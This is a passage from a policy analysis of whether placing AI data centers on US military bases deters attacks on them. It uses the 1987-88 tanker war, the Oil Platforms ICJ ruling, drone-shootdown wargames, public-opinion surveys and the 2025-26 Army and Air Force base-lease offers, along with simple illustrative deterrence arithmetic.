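The responses grew, but Washington kept each one smaller than some commanders wanted. For the October strike, Reagan chose one target from a list of six and added a 20-minute warning so the Iranians could leave. The oil platforms he chose were idle because Iraq had already damaged them. In April, Crowe had to argue for sinking a ship because other officials wanted to hit little more than a couple of platforms. In the first section's inequality, the flag seems to have raised p, the chance of retaliation, while the fear of a wider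 war held down R, the harm it would do. An attacker that expects to lose only two idle oil platforms may accept that loss.

### Did the flag deter attacks?

A United Nations count shows which flags the damaged ships were flying. The Naval Institute warns that other counts differ considerably.

| Flag | Ships attacked in 1986 | Ships attacked in 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 20 | 26 |
| Panama | 11 | 16 |
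| Kuwait | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 0 | 2 |
| Soviet Union | 0 | 2 |
| All flags | 84 | 169 |

These totals are a poor measure of risk without the number of ships sailing under each flag. The Naval Institute estimates that attackers hit between 1 and 2 percent of the ships that passed through the Gulf. Earnest Will escorted 259 ships over its fourteen months, according to Yacoubian's *U.S.-Iran Showdown in the Gulf*, and the Naval Historical Society of Australia records the *Bridgeton* as the only case of weapons damage to an American convoy. That is one hit in 259 ships, or about 0.4 percent, compared with the three to five hits expected at the general rate. The difference is encouraging, but the numbers are small. If the true risk was 1 percent, there would still be about a one-in-four chance of one hit or fewer.

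The US flag also came with warship escorts, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two. By late 1987 some British and French captains were quietly letting ships of other nationalities follow their convoys, and the Naval Institute thought this sometimes protected those ships, even though they had not been reflagged. The *Sea Isle City* had the flag but no escort when the missile hit it. Both cases suggest that much of the protection came from the warships, partly because they could shoot back. For a data center, a base's air defenses may likewise matter more than the site's status as military land.

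The best evidence that the US flag deterred Iran comes from the six months between the two American reprisals. Iran carried out 27 attacks on shipping in November and December 1987 alone. Yet when the United States later defended its reprisals in court, it cited no new attack on a US-flagged merchant ship between October 1987 and the mining of the *Roberts*. After the first reprisal, Iran apparently avoided attacking US-flagged merchant ships with weapons it could aim, as opposed to mines.

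Iran kept attacking other ships. Attacks on ships sailing to or from Kuwait rose from 10 in 1986 to 40 in 1987, and 16 of the 40 came after the escorts began. The two figures for 1987 come from different counts, but together they imply about three and a half attacks a month before the escorts and three a month afterwards, or about four excluding a lull of nearly six weeks. There is no clear sign that reflagging made Kuwait's trade as a whole safer or more dangerous. The reflagged ships mostly carried refined products and liquefied gas, and Kuwait still depended on ships under other flags to export most of its crude oil. Three attacks on such ships in December reportedly threatened its deliveries to Europe and East Asia.

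The totals also don't show that the flag drew Iran into attacking more often. Iran made 32 attacks in the first half of 1987 and 59 in the second, but Iraq's attacks rose from 33 to 55, and Iran usually attacked in retaliation for Iraqi strikes. The mines are better evidence that the flag drew attacks. Mobley writes that Iran laid them along the convoys' routes, which suggests that the escorted ships had become targets. Richer replies that Iran was using mines against shipping before the escorts started, and had no particular reason to expect a frigate to hit one.

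It is clearer that Iran could disown the weapons that hit US-flagged merchant ships. The *Bridgeton* hit a mine, and a long-range missile struck the *Sea Isle City*. Iran often attacked other ships with speedboats or gunfire after carefully identifying the target. This contrast fits well with Slack's prediction that an enemy will look for ways around a tripwire.

The escorts did not end Iran's campaign. The Harvard Crimson's *Iranian Boat Hits Saudi Tanker in Gulf* reported that, after Praying Mantis, Iranian speedboats attacked a Saudi-owned tanker under the Liberian flag, and that the Reagan administration planned to let American commanders defend ships of other nationalities. The attacks stopped when Iran accepted a ceasefire in the summer of 1988. Richer credits this mainly to eight years of exhausting war and Iraq's recapture of the Fao Peninsula, which had been Iran's chief bargaining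 chip.

### The *Oil Platforms* judgment

Iran sued the United States in the International Court of Justice over the destroyed platforms. The case, *Oil Platforms* (2003), arose under a 1955 treaty between the two countries that allowed measures necessary to protect a country's essential security interests. The Court read that clause in light of the general international law on the use of force, so the United States had to show that it had acted in self-defense against an armed attack on itself. Only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks, and a state cannot claim self-defense in response to a lesser one.

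The judges found, by fourteen votes to two, that the treaty's security clause did not justify the American strikes. Herbert Smith Freehills' *International Law Briefing* (2003) notes that the Court also found that the United States had not breached the treaty, so Iran did not win the case.

Part of the American case concerned the *Texaco Caribbean*, a tanker that hit a mine in August 1987. The United States relied on the ship's American ownership, but the Court held that an attack on it was not in itself an attack on the United States, because it was sailing under the Panamanian flag. The judges did not say that a single attack on a US-flagged merchant ship would have amounted to an armed attack. Even taking the incidents together and assuming that Iran was responsible for all of them, the Court did not find an armed attack.

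The Court took the mining of the *Roberts* more seriously and did not rule out that mining a single warship could trigger the right of self-defense. But it found the evidence against Iran inconclusive, because both sides had been laying mines. Divers and minesweepers had found other mines nearby with Iranian serial numbers, evidence the Court called highly suggestive but did not accept as proof.

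The evidence about the *Sea Isle City* was weaker. The United States had no fragments of the missile, and the judges could not make out Iranian launch sites in its satellite images. A Kuwaiti officer testified to seeing a missile pass overhead, but the statement was given ten years later, and the Arabic version omitted the direction of flight. Iran suggested that Iraq had fired the missile to draw the Americans in. The United States had to prove that Iran was responsible, so the Court did not have to decide which country had fired it. The judges also thought that a missile launched from more than 100 kilometers away could not have been aimed at that particular ship.

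Even if the United States had proved an armed attack, its response would have had to be necessary and proportionate to count as self-defense. The Court doubted that destroying the platforms was necessary, because the United States had repeatedly complained to Iran about mines but never about military activity on the platforms. It also considered Praying Mantis a disproportionate response to an unidentified party's mining of one ship, which killed nobody.

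### What this means for a data center abroad

A data center has no flag of registry, so if a missile hits one that an American company owns in another country, the nearest precedent is the *Texaco Caribbean*. American ownership would not by itself make the strike an attack on the United States. The host country would have the stronger claim to be the victim, and it could ask the United States to help defend it. The Court noted that the United States had not claimed to be acting in collective self-defense, which would have required a request from a state that considered itself the victim of an armed attack. American forces could therefore lawfully respond to a strike on a company's data center off base, but the host government would have to ask them to.

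A data center on an American base abroad would be closer to the *Roberts*. A serious strike on the base could count as an armed attack on the United States regardless of who owned the servers, which is a legal advantage of co-location. That advantage would be less certain if the missile destroyed only the company's building and harmed no soldiers or military equipment, because the Court left open how much damage is enough. The attacker could also argue that someone else had fired, or that it had been aiming at something else, though the second argument would be harder to believe for a guided weapon than it was for a mine.

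The judgment matters less for deterrence than this may suggest, because the United States struck three days after the *Sea Isle City* attack and the Court ruled sixteen years later. An attacker has more reason to worry about what a president will do that week than about a later ruling. But a clear legal claim helps win allies' support, and a reluctant government can use a weak one as an excuse to stay out.

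### American ownership without a flag

In August 2025 Russia struck an American-owned factory in Ukraine. President Trump had earlier said that the presence of American business guaranteed security against Russian aggression, according to dev.ua's *And this is also a target for the Russians*. On this theory, Russia would hold back for fear of harming American interests, even if nobody stationed troops or promised to retaliate.

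Early on August 21, two Russian cruise missiles hit a plant in Mukachevo, in the far west of Ukraine, according to Bloomberg's *Russian Missiles Strike US Electronics Plant in West Ukraine* (2025). The plant, owned by the electronics company Flex, made household goods such as coffee machines. Flex said in a statement published in EMSNow's *Russian Missile Strike on Ukraine Hits Flex Facility* (2025) that the site had never had any role in military production. The number of injured rose to 21.

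President Zelensky called the Russian strike on the Flex plant in Mukachevo a deliberate attack on American property and asked for sanctions and tariffs in response. UNITED24 Media's *A Strike Against American Business* reports that the head of the American Chamber of Commerce in Ukraine expected Trump to react. The next day Trump said he had told Vladimir Putin he was "not happy" about the strike, and added that he was not happy about anything to do with the war (RBC-Ukraine, *Trump reacts to Russian strike on Flex plant in Mukachevo*, 2025). He announced no penalty.

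American ownership may even have made the plant a target. Euromaidan Press' *Two days of fire in Mukachevo, 21 wounded* (2025) reported that the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, concluded that Russia had hit the plant to discourage foreign investment, and had prepared the attack for weeks before Trump and Putin met in Alaska that month. If that is right, American ownership raised V, the value of destroying the plant, without raising the expected cost. Russia's motive is uncertain, though, because the plant was one of many targets that night, when Russia launched 574 drones along with its missiles in its third-largest air assault of the war.

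The missile that hit the *Sea Isle City* wounded about as many people as the Flex strike, and American forces retaliated within three days. The tanker had an American flag, an American captain and a public promise of protection, whereas the factory had only an American owner. But Iran in 1987 was isolated and running short of weapons, while Russia in 2025 had nuclear weapons and was discussing a peace settlement with Trump. A flag over the factory would have made Trump's mild response more embarrassing, but he might still have responded that way.

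## The US drone Iran shot down in 2019: whether losing a machine triggers retaliation

The drone that Iran shot down on June 20, 2019 belonged to the US Navy and had nobody aboard, unlike the Flex factory, which belonged to a company and had people inside. A data center on a military base would be somewhat like the drone, because the state would protect it and it would contain many expensive machines but few people.

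### The shootdown and the American response

The drone was an RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large, remotely piloted surveillance aircraft that cost about $130 million. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, which the United States denied. Tension had been rising since President Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran. The World's *Ladder theory* (2022) argues that because the aircraft was a drone, the incident did not start a wider war.

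The United States prepared to strike three Iranian sites that night. Trump wrote on Twitter the next day that he had asked how many people would die, that a general had said 150, and that he had stopped the strike ten minutes before it was due. He called the strike "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone." *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) also quotes Trump as saying, "We had nobody in the drone," and adding that a crew would have made a big difference. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead. According to The Washington Post, American cyberattacks in this period hit an Iranian computer system used to plan attacks on oil tankers.

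Iran may have expected this restraint. An Iranian commander said afterwards that an American patrol plane with 35 people aboard had been flying near the drone, and that Iran had chosen not to shoot down the plane. If that is true, Iran chose to destroy US government property without killing any Americans.

Trump's explanation fits the idea that machines make poor tripwires, but he had other reasons to hold back. He had campaigned against wars in the Middle East, and the dispute over the drone's position gave him an excuse. He was also weighing 150 expected Iranian deaths against no American ones, so he might have approved a strike on empty buildings.

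The following winter is a better comparison because it involved the same president and adversary. In December 2019 rockets hit an Iraqi base and killed an American contractor. The United States bombed the Iranian-backed militia it blamed, and a week after the rocket attack it killed Qassem Soleimani, a senior Iranian general. Iran then fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. The missiles injured many soldiers but killed nobody, and Trump responded with sanctions rather than the air strikes that had followed the contractor's death. But he may have felt that he could stop there because the United States had just killed Soleimani.

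Lin-Greenberg gives a similar pair of cases from 2015. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. But countries do not always strike back when their people are killed. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing all 31 people aboard, President Nixon sent a large naval force to the area but never ordered a strike.

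### Wargames with and without a crew

Real shootdowns differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of having a crew aboard, so Lin-Greenberg designed a simulated crisis in which little else varied between teams. The players were 28 people with military experience, in seven teams of three to five. In the scenario, Dakastan, an American ally, has a territorial dispute with its neighbor Katunia, and a Katunian missile shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan. Four randomly chosen teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was an MC-12 Liberty, a small propeller plane, and that its crew of four had died. Each team had 30 minutes to write a response plan for a senior commander.

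| What the teams recommended or discussed | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost a crew (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| A military operation to recover or destroy wreckage or recover bodies | 1, "if easy" | 2 |
| Weakening Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Punishing Katunia | 0 | 2 |
| Fear of looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| Fear of unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |

There were only seven games, but the three teams that recommended strikes were exactly the three that had lost a crew. If the crew had made no difference, the chance of that match would have been 1 in 35.

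The players who lost a drone joked about it, and one suggested sending Katunia a bill. That player's team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." But the teams that lost a drone didn't want to ignore the attack, and they worried about looking weak roughly as often as the teams that lost a crewed aircraft. One planned to escort later drones with fighter jets and threatened force if Katunia attacked again. Another planned a show of force near the disputed region. Concern for reputation seems to have pushed both groups toward a response, and the deaths of the crew made the teams that lost a crewed aircraft willing to bomb a target.

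Lin-Greenberg then gave a similar scenario to 158 US military officers and asked them to choose from five responses, from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average they chose a stronger response when the aircraft had a pilot, even if the pilot survived. This suggests that an attack that endangers people can provoke retaliation even if it kills nobody. The mining of the *Samuel B. Roberts* is consistent with this, since it killed nobody but led to the largest American reprisal of the tanker war.

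These results may not apply to a data center, for several reasons. The Predator cost about $4 million and the MC-12 about $17 million, so the teams that lost a crew had also lost a more expensive aircraft, although none of them mentioned money. One player called the Predator mostly disposable, but a large AI data center is not, since it can cost more than a hundred times as much as the Global Hawk. The players were also advising a commander in an imaginary crisis, with no voters to answer to and no real enemy to fear.

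The players' reasoning suggests that a very expensive machine might work as a tripwire. They talked more about preventing the next attack than about anger. Lin-Greenberg expects that repeated drone losses could bring a harsher response, especially once they weaken a country's ability to fight. A government that depended on a few enormous data centers might reach that point after losing one, and retaliate to protect the rest even if nobody had died.

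Restraint may also encourage attacks. In a separate wargame, Lin-Greenberg found evidence that leaders who expect little retaliation for shooting down a drone may be more willing to do it. Similarly, an attacker who thinks a government will tolerate the loss of an unstaffed data center has less reason not to attack it.

### Public support after attacks on troops

Poast and Reiter based their criticism of tripwires, described earlier, on historical cases. Musgrave and Ward tested one part of the theory directly, with two survey experiments about hypothetical attacks on American troops overseas. *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* reports that the attacks increased Americans' support for escalation "only modestly," and that the answers suggested a desire for revenge more than worry about the country's reputation.

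If a desire for revenge drives public support for retaliation, a data center is a weak tripwire. An attack on one would kill few people, and even soldiers' deaths raise that support only modestly.

A survey described in HotAir's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?* (2018) asked Americans whether the United States should intervene on behalf of a country under attack, and varied how many American troops were already there. Support was about 3 percentage points higher when troops were present than when there were none, whether there were a few thousand or tens of thousands. An alliance treaty and approval by the UN Security Council each added about 5 points. The chance of winning mattered much more, with support about 15 points lower when the intervention would probably fail than when it would almost certainly succeed.

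These respondents read that troops were present, not that any had been killed, so the survey does not measure the full effect of a tripwire. It gives some support to the idea that a small force signals as much as a large one, but the signal is weak in both cases. From these figures, a tripwire also seems to work less well against a strong enemy, because the public doubts that fighting one would succeed.

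American deaths had a large effect in the wargames but a small one in Musgrave and Ward's study, possibly because participants were asked about different decisions. The officers in the wargames could choose a single strike on a missile site, a small action that ends quickly. Musgrave and Ward asked about escalating a conflict or defending another country, which could mean a long war. Voters may think the deaths of a few soldiers justify a strike but not a war. If so, a tripwire can make a limited reprisal more likely without making a major war much more likely. In 1987 and 1988, the United States carried out only limited reprisals against Iran, and they did not stop Iran's attacks on other shipping.

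### Attacks on infrastructure

No one appears to have published an experiment about an attack on a data center. The closest evidence is a study of attacks on railways by Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021), *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*. In October 2018 they showed realistic television news reports to people in the United States, Britain and Israel, 1,848 of whom took part in the main experiment. Two groups saw terrorists derail a train, killing seven passengers, and two saw them steal tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. Within each pair, one group saw a cyber attack and the other a conventional one. A fifth group saw no report.

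Respondents then rated their support for cyber and missile strikes on a scale from 1 to 6. Support was lowest after the cyberattack that only stole money, about 0.4 points below support after the deadly conventional attack. Support for retaliation was as high after a deadly cyberattack as after a deadly conventional one. Anger, but not anxiety, explained a substantial part of the effect.

Shandler and colleagues call this a lethality threshold, but the finding is uncertain evidence of how Americans would react to a wrecked server hall. The difference of 0.4 is small on a six-point scale and came mainly from the British and Israeli respondents. The Americans' responses did not clearly differ between the kinds of attack. The attack without deaths was also a theft, and stolen credit card numbers would probably anger people less than footage of burning buildings.

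Two other surveys suggest that Americans do not need deaths to support a forceful response. Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, found that support for escalation after a cyberattack rises with economic damage as well as casualties. In the second survey, reported in The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*, only 42 percent of Americans wanted a digital or physical offensive operation in response to SolarWinds, a hack of American government agencies and companies that the United States attributed to Russia. But when the pollsters described a Russian-sponsored physical attack on the United States that stole large amounts of personal data, more than two thirds wanted one.

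This is probably the best evidence that a data center could work as a tripwire. Physical intrusion seems to provoke people even when the attacker takes only data, and a missile strike is more provocative than a break-in. But the scenario was set inside the United States, where the threat of retaliation is already believable, so it provides little evidence about a data center on a base in another country.

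### Whose lives are at stake in a server hall

A large data center usually employs between a few dozen and a few hundred people. They work in shifts, so at night there may be only a small crew of technicians and guards on a site that cost billions of dollars. Construction can require over a thousand workers. A building site with that many Americans on it might therefore be a better tripwire than the finished data center, although it would have little computing power to protect.

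An attacker can also keep deaths low by striking at night, aiming at the transformers and cooling equipment outside the building, or giving a warning, as the US Navy did before it shelled Iran's oil platforms. The attacker could then say that it had tried to spare people.

Soldiers elsewhere on the base could supply the missing lives, but only if the attack is likely to endanger them. Let d be the chance that a strike on the data center kills soldiers, a the chance of retaliation if it does, and b the chance if it does not. The overall chance of retaliation, p in the first section's inequality, is then

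p = da + (1 − d)b

Suppose that a is 0.8 and b is 0.3. If the data center is on a remote part of the base and d is only 0.1, p is 0.08 + 0.27 = 0.35, slightly higher than the 0.30 for an empty base. If the data center is next to barracks and d is 0.6, p rises to 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the distance between the servers and the soldiers could matter more than whether they are on the same base. Even 0.60 is below the 0.65 needed to deter the attack in the first section's example.

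The formula may understate the effect of a base, because b could also be higher there. The officers in Lin-Greenberg's survey wanted a stronger response when a pilot had been in danger and survived, and a missile landing near barracks would endanger many people. An attacker also cannot be sure of its aim, since a drone damaged by air defenses may crash into a dormitory, and it would have to consider that risk beforehand. Attacks with cheap, inaccurate weapons might therefore be easier to deter than attacks with precise ones.

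A government could deliberately raise d by housing troops beside the servers. But it would be risking soldiers' lives to protect machines that mostly belong to a company, which would be hard to justify to the soldiers' families. It would also lose one advantage of Delaney's remote sites, where an attack would kill fewer people.

Sabotage and cyberattacks avoid the soldiers almost entirely. A cyberattack on the cooling controls can damage the chips without anyone crossing the fence, and a saboteur can cut the power or fiber-optic lines miles away. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a study of how people react to covert attacks, cites earlier surveys in which the public was less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* found in an experiment with 2,025 Americans that doubt about who was responsible lowers support further.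 Respondents gave rival countries less benefit of the doubt than allies, so an obvious enemy could not rely on anonymity, but it would still be more likely to avoid retaliation than if it had fired a missile.

An attack on a data center could also kill people far away if it interrupted services that hospitals or emergency dispatchers depended on. The public might then demand the same response as if the attack had killed people directly. This risk depends on what the servers do, since a cluster that only trains new AI models could burn down without directly endangering anyone outside it.

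## Commercial data centers on US Army and Air Force land

Since October 2025, the US Air Force and Army have offered companies long leases on base land for commercial data centers. All of the bases are in the United States, where, by Schelling's reasoning about California, a tripwire would add the least deterrence. But the leases show how co-location would work in practice, including how loosely a data center on a base may be tied to the armed forces.

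### The offers

The Air Force went first, inviting bids on October 15, 2025 for land at five bases: Arnold in Tennessee, Edwards in California, Davis-Monthan in Arizona, Robins in Georgia, and Joint Base McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey. Private companies would finance, build, own and run the data centers, and each project had to reach at least 100 megawatts, according to the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*. According to its *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?*, the parcels at Edwards lie along the inside of the base's perimeter and range from about 100 to more than 550 acres. In February 2026 the Air Force also asked companies whether they were interested in three sites in Alaska, as it explained in *DAF exploring lease opportunities for data centers in Alaska*.

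The Army followed in January 2026, when its *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026) offered 50-year leases at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, Fort Bragg in North Carolina, and Fort Bliss and Fort Hood in Texas. In March, *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) announced that the Army had conditionally chosen two companies and begun exclusive negotiations with them. The investment firm Carlyle would build on about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss and start operating in fiscal year 2027. CyrusOne, a data center company that KKR and BlackRock own through their funds, would build on about 1,201 acres at Dugway and start operating two years later. Bloomberg Government's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026) expected each project to cost the companies billions of dollars. In April, when the Army still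 had no definitive agreement with Carlyle, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the Fort Bliss site would need about three gigawatts of power.

On November 19 the Army made its largest offer, for the nine bases mentioned in the first section. The leases would last 25 years with a possible extension, and companies have until January 18, 2027 to bid, as Cook reported. *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026), from the small Ohio news outlet J News Network, says the Army would most like hardened, physically isolated campuses for Top Secret work, followed by large data centers for AI and other heavy computing.

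### The reasons officials give

The Army's stated objective in its January solicitation is to "maximize the financial return" from land that it does not use much but wants to keep. The Air Force also expects payment in cash or services, and it has suggested that the revenue at Edwards could help pay for gyms and chapels. *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) links the November offer to a wider Army program to bring private investment into defense infrastructure.

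Both services also want electricity. If a developer builds a dedicated power source, the Air Force requires that the base have the first right to buy its power during a grid outage. In June 2026 the Army offered land at seven other installations for power plants alone because it wanted secure, independent power for its bases, according to the U.S. Army's *Army launches tranche II of Strategic Capital Initiatives focused on energy resilience*. The Army still had that aim in November. The companies' plants would have to restore a base's electricity within an hour of a grid failure and supply it for at least 14 days.

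Speed is another reason. Both services cite President Trump's July 2025 order to accelerate federal permits for data centers. CoStar, a real estate information company, describes the policy as a way to avoid the land shortages and slow approvals that delay projects elsewhere.

The Army also says it needs the computing power. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll called AI "a strategic asset for the Army" and the data centers a critical resource when he announced the first two deals. Truthout's *Wall Street Is Pairing Up With the Army to Build Data Centers* quotes another senior official, who wanted the data centers for drone swarms, simulations and real-time analysis of operations.

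The January solicitation, the March announcement and the Air Force's answers to common questions do not mention deterring attacks on the data centers. Any tripwire the leases create is a by-product. Nobody has told adversaries that the data centers will be protected, as Washington did for the eleven reflagged tankers when it announced in advance which ships it would protect.

The leases are also a weak signal to an enemy of whether the government would fight for the data centers. By Gartzke and Kagotani's reasoning, a garrison signals commitment because the government pays for it, but here the companies pay for the construction and the government collects rent. The Army required that a project be viable without any contribution from the Army, and advertised the March deals as having no upfront cost to taxpayers.

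Some people describe data centers in more military terms. *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war* (Ma, 2026) reports that David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, considers Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers proof that such sites are an extension of national power. But Deptula was arguing that the United States needs more computing capacity, not that it should use military bases to protect that capacity.

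### What ties a data center to the state

The ties differ a good deal between the offers.

| | Air Force, October 2025 | Army deals, March 2026 | Army offer, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner and operator | Private company | Private company | Private company |
| Users of the chips | Mainly commercial customers | The Army takes a share, and the company may sell the rest | Top Secret work preferred, large AI data centers second |
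| Length of lease | Typically 50 years or more | 50 years | 25 years, with a possible extension |
| Power for the base | First right to buy in an outage, if the site has its own source | Source for Fort Bliss still under review in April | Back within an hour, for at least 14 days |

In every case the government keeps the land and a company owns the building. This arrangement resembles that of the *Sea Isle City*, which had an American flag and a Kuwaiti owner. Both Army solicitations also require the company to restore the land before the lease ends.

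Who uses the chips matters more. The Air Force does not require or guarantee that it will use the data centers itself, although *Air Force planning to lease land at bases* (Mesch, 2025) notes that it may buy services from them. Without such a contract, a data center's only military connection would be its location. Under the Army's first deals, a spokesperson told Truthout, the Army would take "a key portion" of the computing instead of cash rent, to support its warfighting, and the companies could sell excess capacity commercially. An enemy that destroyed the servers at Fort Bliss would therefore destroy part of the Army's own computing supply.

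That raises both p and V from the first section, the chance that Washington retaliates and the value to an enemy of destroying the site. Top Secret work would presumably raise both further. The Army's preferred campuses would meet ICD 705, the standard that American intelligence agencies use for facilities that handle their most sensitive secrets. The standard deals mostly with intruders and eavesdroppers, so a campus could meet it and still be vulnerable to a missile.

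However, military work can raise V without a base. *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026) describes a lawsuit over a Mississippi power plant that supplies xAI's commercial data centers near Memphis. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told the court that American forces had used xAI's model Grok to help deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in the first four days of the war with Iran. Stanley argued that closing the plant would leave xAI less capacity to train later versions of Grok.

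Any enemy can learn from the filing that commercial data centers off base contribute to American targeting, although it does not show that the servers near Memphis ran the software used in combat. A purely commercial data center at Edwards might be a less valuable target than off-base centers that do this work, even though it is on a military base.

The Air Force says it will make every effort to set up a new perimeter so that workers can reach the data center without passing through base security. Where that is not feasible, workers will have to meet the base's security requirements. A separate entrance suits a business with hundreds of construction workers and many commercial customers, but it makes the site look more like adjacent property than part of the base.

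Soldiers would often be some distance from the data centers. Four of the nine bases in the November offer are depots or arsenals, which make, store or maintain equipment and have far fewer soldiers than Fort Bragg or Fort Hood. CoStar describes most of the proposed military sites as remote and lists separation from homes among what developers like about bases. Distance from soldiers weakens the tripwire because it lowers d, the chance that a strike on the data center kills soldiers.

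It is less clear who would defend the buildings. Bidders in the Army's first round had to submit their own plan against cyber, physical and supply-chain risks, according to DefenseScoop's *Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations*. The Army also included "securing" the facility among the company's duties for the power plants it proposed in June. These requirements suggest that the company would handle everyday security, but they don't specify whether the base would shoot down a drone heading for the servers, which may be the most useful thing a base could do for its tenant. A lease adds little protection against ballistic missiles, because the armed forces would try to stop one heading for any American city.

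### An open attack on American soil

The United States would very probably retaliate for an open missile strike anywhere on its territory, so p can't rise much. V can still change, and so can L, the legal and political penalty. As before, the numbers are invented.

| | V | p | R | L | Expected cost (pR + L) | Margin of deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off base | 10 | 0.95 | 20 | 5 | 24 | 14 |
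| On base | 14 | 0.97 | 20 | 1 | 20.4 | 6.4 |

The last column is the attacker's expected net loss, which is the expected cost minus V. Off base, retaliation costs 0.95 × 20 = 19 and the penalty adds 5. On base, retaliation costs 0.97 × 20 = 19.4 and the penalty adds only 1. The attacker holds back in both cases, but the net loss falls from 14 to 6.4. Even if the base made retaliation certain, that would add only 0.05 × 20 = 1 to the net loss, while the changes in V and L together reduce it by 8.

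A smaller margin makes no difference as long as the attacker still holds back. It could matter in a war already under way, when R should include only the extra harm from this attack. Suppose R falls from 20 to 10. The attacker's expected loss off base is then 9.5 + 5 = 14.5, which still exceeds the gain of 10. On base it is 9.7 + 1 = 10.7, which is less than the gain of 14, so the attacker would gain by attacking. In this example, moving the data center onto a base removes deterrence only in wartime.

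R is the least certain of these numbers. Retaliation for a missile strike on American soil could be far worse than anything the United States did to Iran in 1987 and 1988. With R at 400, moving to a base would break even, because the 0.02 rise in p would be worth 8. But the margin would be 375 with or without the base, so a tripwire would be unnecessary.

The critics' side of the calculation is also uncertain. A government willing to fire missiles at the United States may not care much about L, and V may already be 14 if the company does important military work elsewhere. If only p changes, the move adds 0.4 to the margin. So for this kind of attack, co-location at home seems to offer a tiny benefit at best, and it could do moderate harm if it brought military work to servers that would otherwise be purely commercial.

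### Sabotage, drones and cyberattacks

An enemy that wanted to damage a data center in the United States would more likely choose an attack it could deny than an open one. The chance of retaliation for a deniable attack is low to begin with, so placing the data center on a military base could raise it more.

The American government must first work out who was responsible and then decide to respond. If i is the chance that it identifies the attacker, and r is the chance that it retaliates once it has, then

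p = ir

Suppose that i is 0.3 and r is 0.4 for an attack on a company's own land, so p is 0.12. If R is still 20, the expected cost of retaliation is 2.4. If the data center were on a base, suppose the government would take the attack more seriously and r would rise to 0.6. The expected cost would then be 0.3 × 0.6 × 20 = 3.6, which is 50% higher but still well below a V of 10 or 14. Even if the government always retaliated against an attacker it had identified, the expected cost would be only 6. The calculation leaves out L, which is small for an unidentified attacker, and an R of 20 is probably too high for a response to sabotage.

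On these numbers, a base would help more by making the attack fail. With V at 14 and an expected cost of 3.6, an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is at least 3.6/14, or about 26 percent, so security would have to stop roughly three attempts in four. Off base, where V is 10 and the expected cost is 2.4, the threshold is 24 percent. Company guards would therefore have to do about equally well, and the base is an advantage only if its security is better than theirs.

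Being on a military base might better protect a data center from intruders and dishonest employees. Military guards and background checks would make it harder to get inside, and a construction site with a thousand workers needs both. But moving the base fence to leave the data center outside would give up much of this protection. Parcels with their own gate and no base checks are the easiest to run as a business, but the base protects them least against sabotage.

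Drones are harder for a company to handle alone. A base with jammers or air defenses could help, if its commander's orders covered the tenant. Being on a base would do less for deterrence, because the government cannot retaliate until it knows whether a small drone belongs to a foreign agent or a careless hobbyist.

Cyberattacks depend on a site's network connections, which can be the same on or off a military base. The physically isolated campuses that the Army prefers should be harder to hack, but isolation would equally help a data center in an industrial park. The earlier survey about the SolarWinds hack suggests that state ownership of the target does not guarantee an angry response either.

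An on-site power plant would remove one easy way to disable a data center, cutting its transmission line. The Army does not list this protection among its reasons for insisting on power. The protection is partial, because a gas turbine usually needs a pipeline from outside the base, and the November rules on backup power cover the base rather than the servers. However, once a base relies on a company's plant during an outage, an enemy can weaken the base by wrecking the plant, which gives the commercial site military value even if no soldier uses its chips.

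### Objections from residents and Congress

Most of the public argument has been about water, electricity and land. Truthout cites an estimate by the news site El Paso Matters that the Fort Bliss project alone could use more electricity than all 460,000 El Paso Electric customers combined. Tyson Slocum of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told Truthout that the leases could become a large public subsidy to private developers and strain the grids around the bases. Veterans for Public Lands called for a pause on data centers on public land shortly before the Army's November offer. In a University of Pennsylvania poll that August, about three in five adults opposed new data centers in their area.

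WHRO's *Military data centers are sparking opposition* (2026) describes local leaders torn between their neighbors' concerns and their communities' traditional support for the military. It adds that these leaders may have no power to stop the projects. Near Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska, one possible site covers part of a recreation area that military families use. Such disputes could slightly weaken a tripwire, since people who fought to keep a data center out may be less inclined to demand revenge if someone sabotages it.

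In July 2026, members of the House of Representatives tried to add conditions on data centers to the annual defense policy bill. Raw Story's *'It's just not right': Lawmakers sound the alarm on sneaky Pentagon move* (2026), which relays Politico's reporting, describes amendments by John Garamendi, a California Democrat, that would require the Pentagon to brief Congress on a data center's effects on nearby communities before construction starts and to publish annual reports. Garamendi questioned whether facilities that use so much water and energy belong on military bases at all. Mike Levin, another California Democrat, complained that the Pentagon had not properly briefed Congress on the plans.

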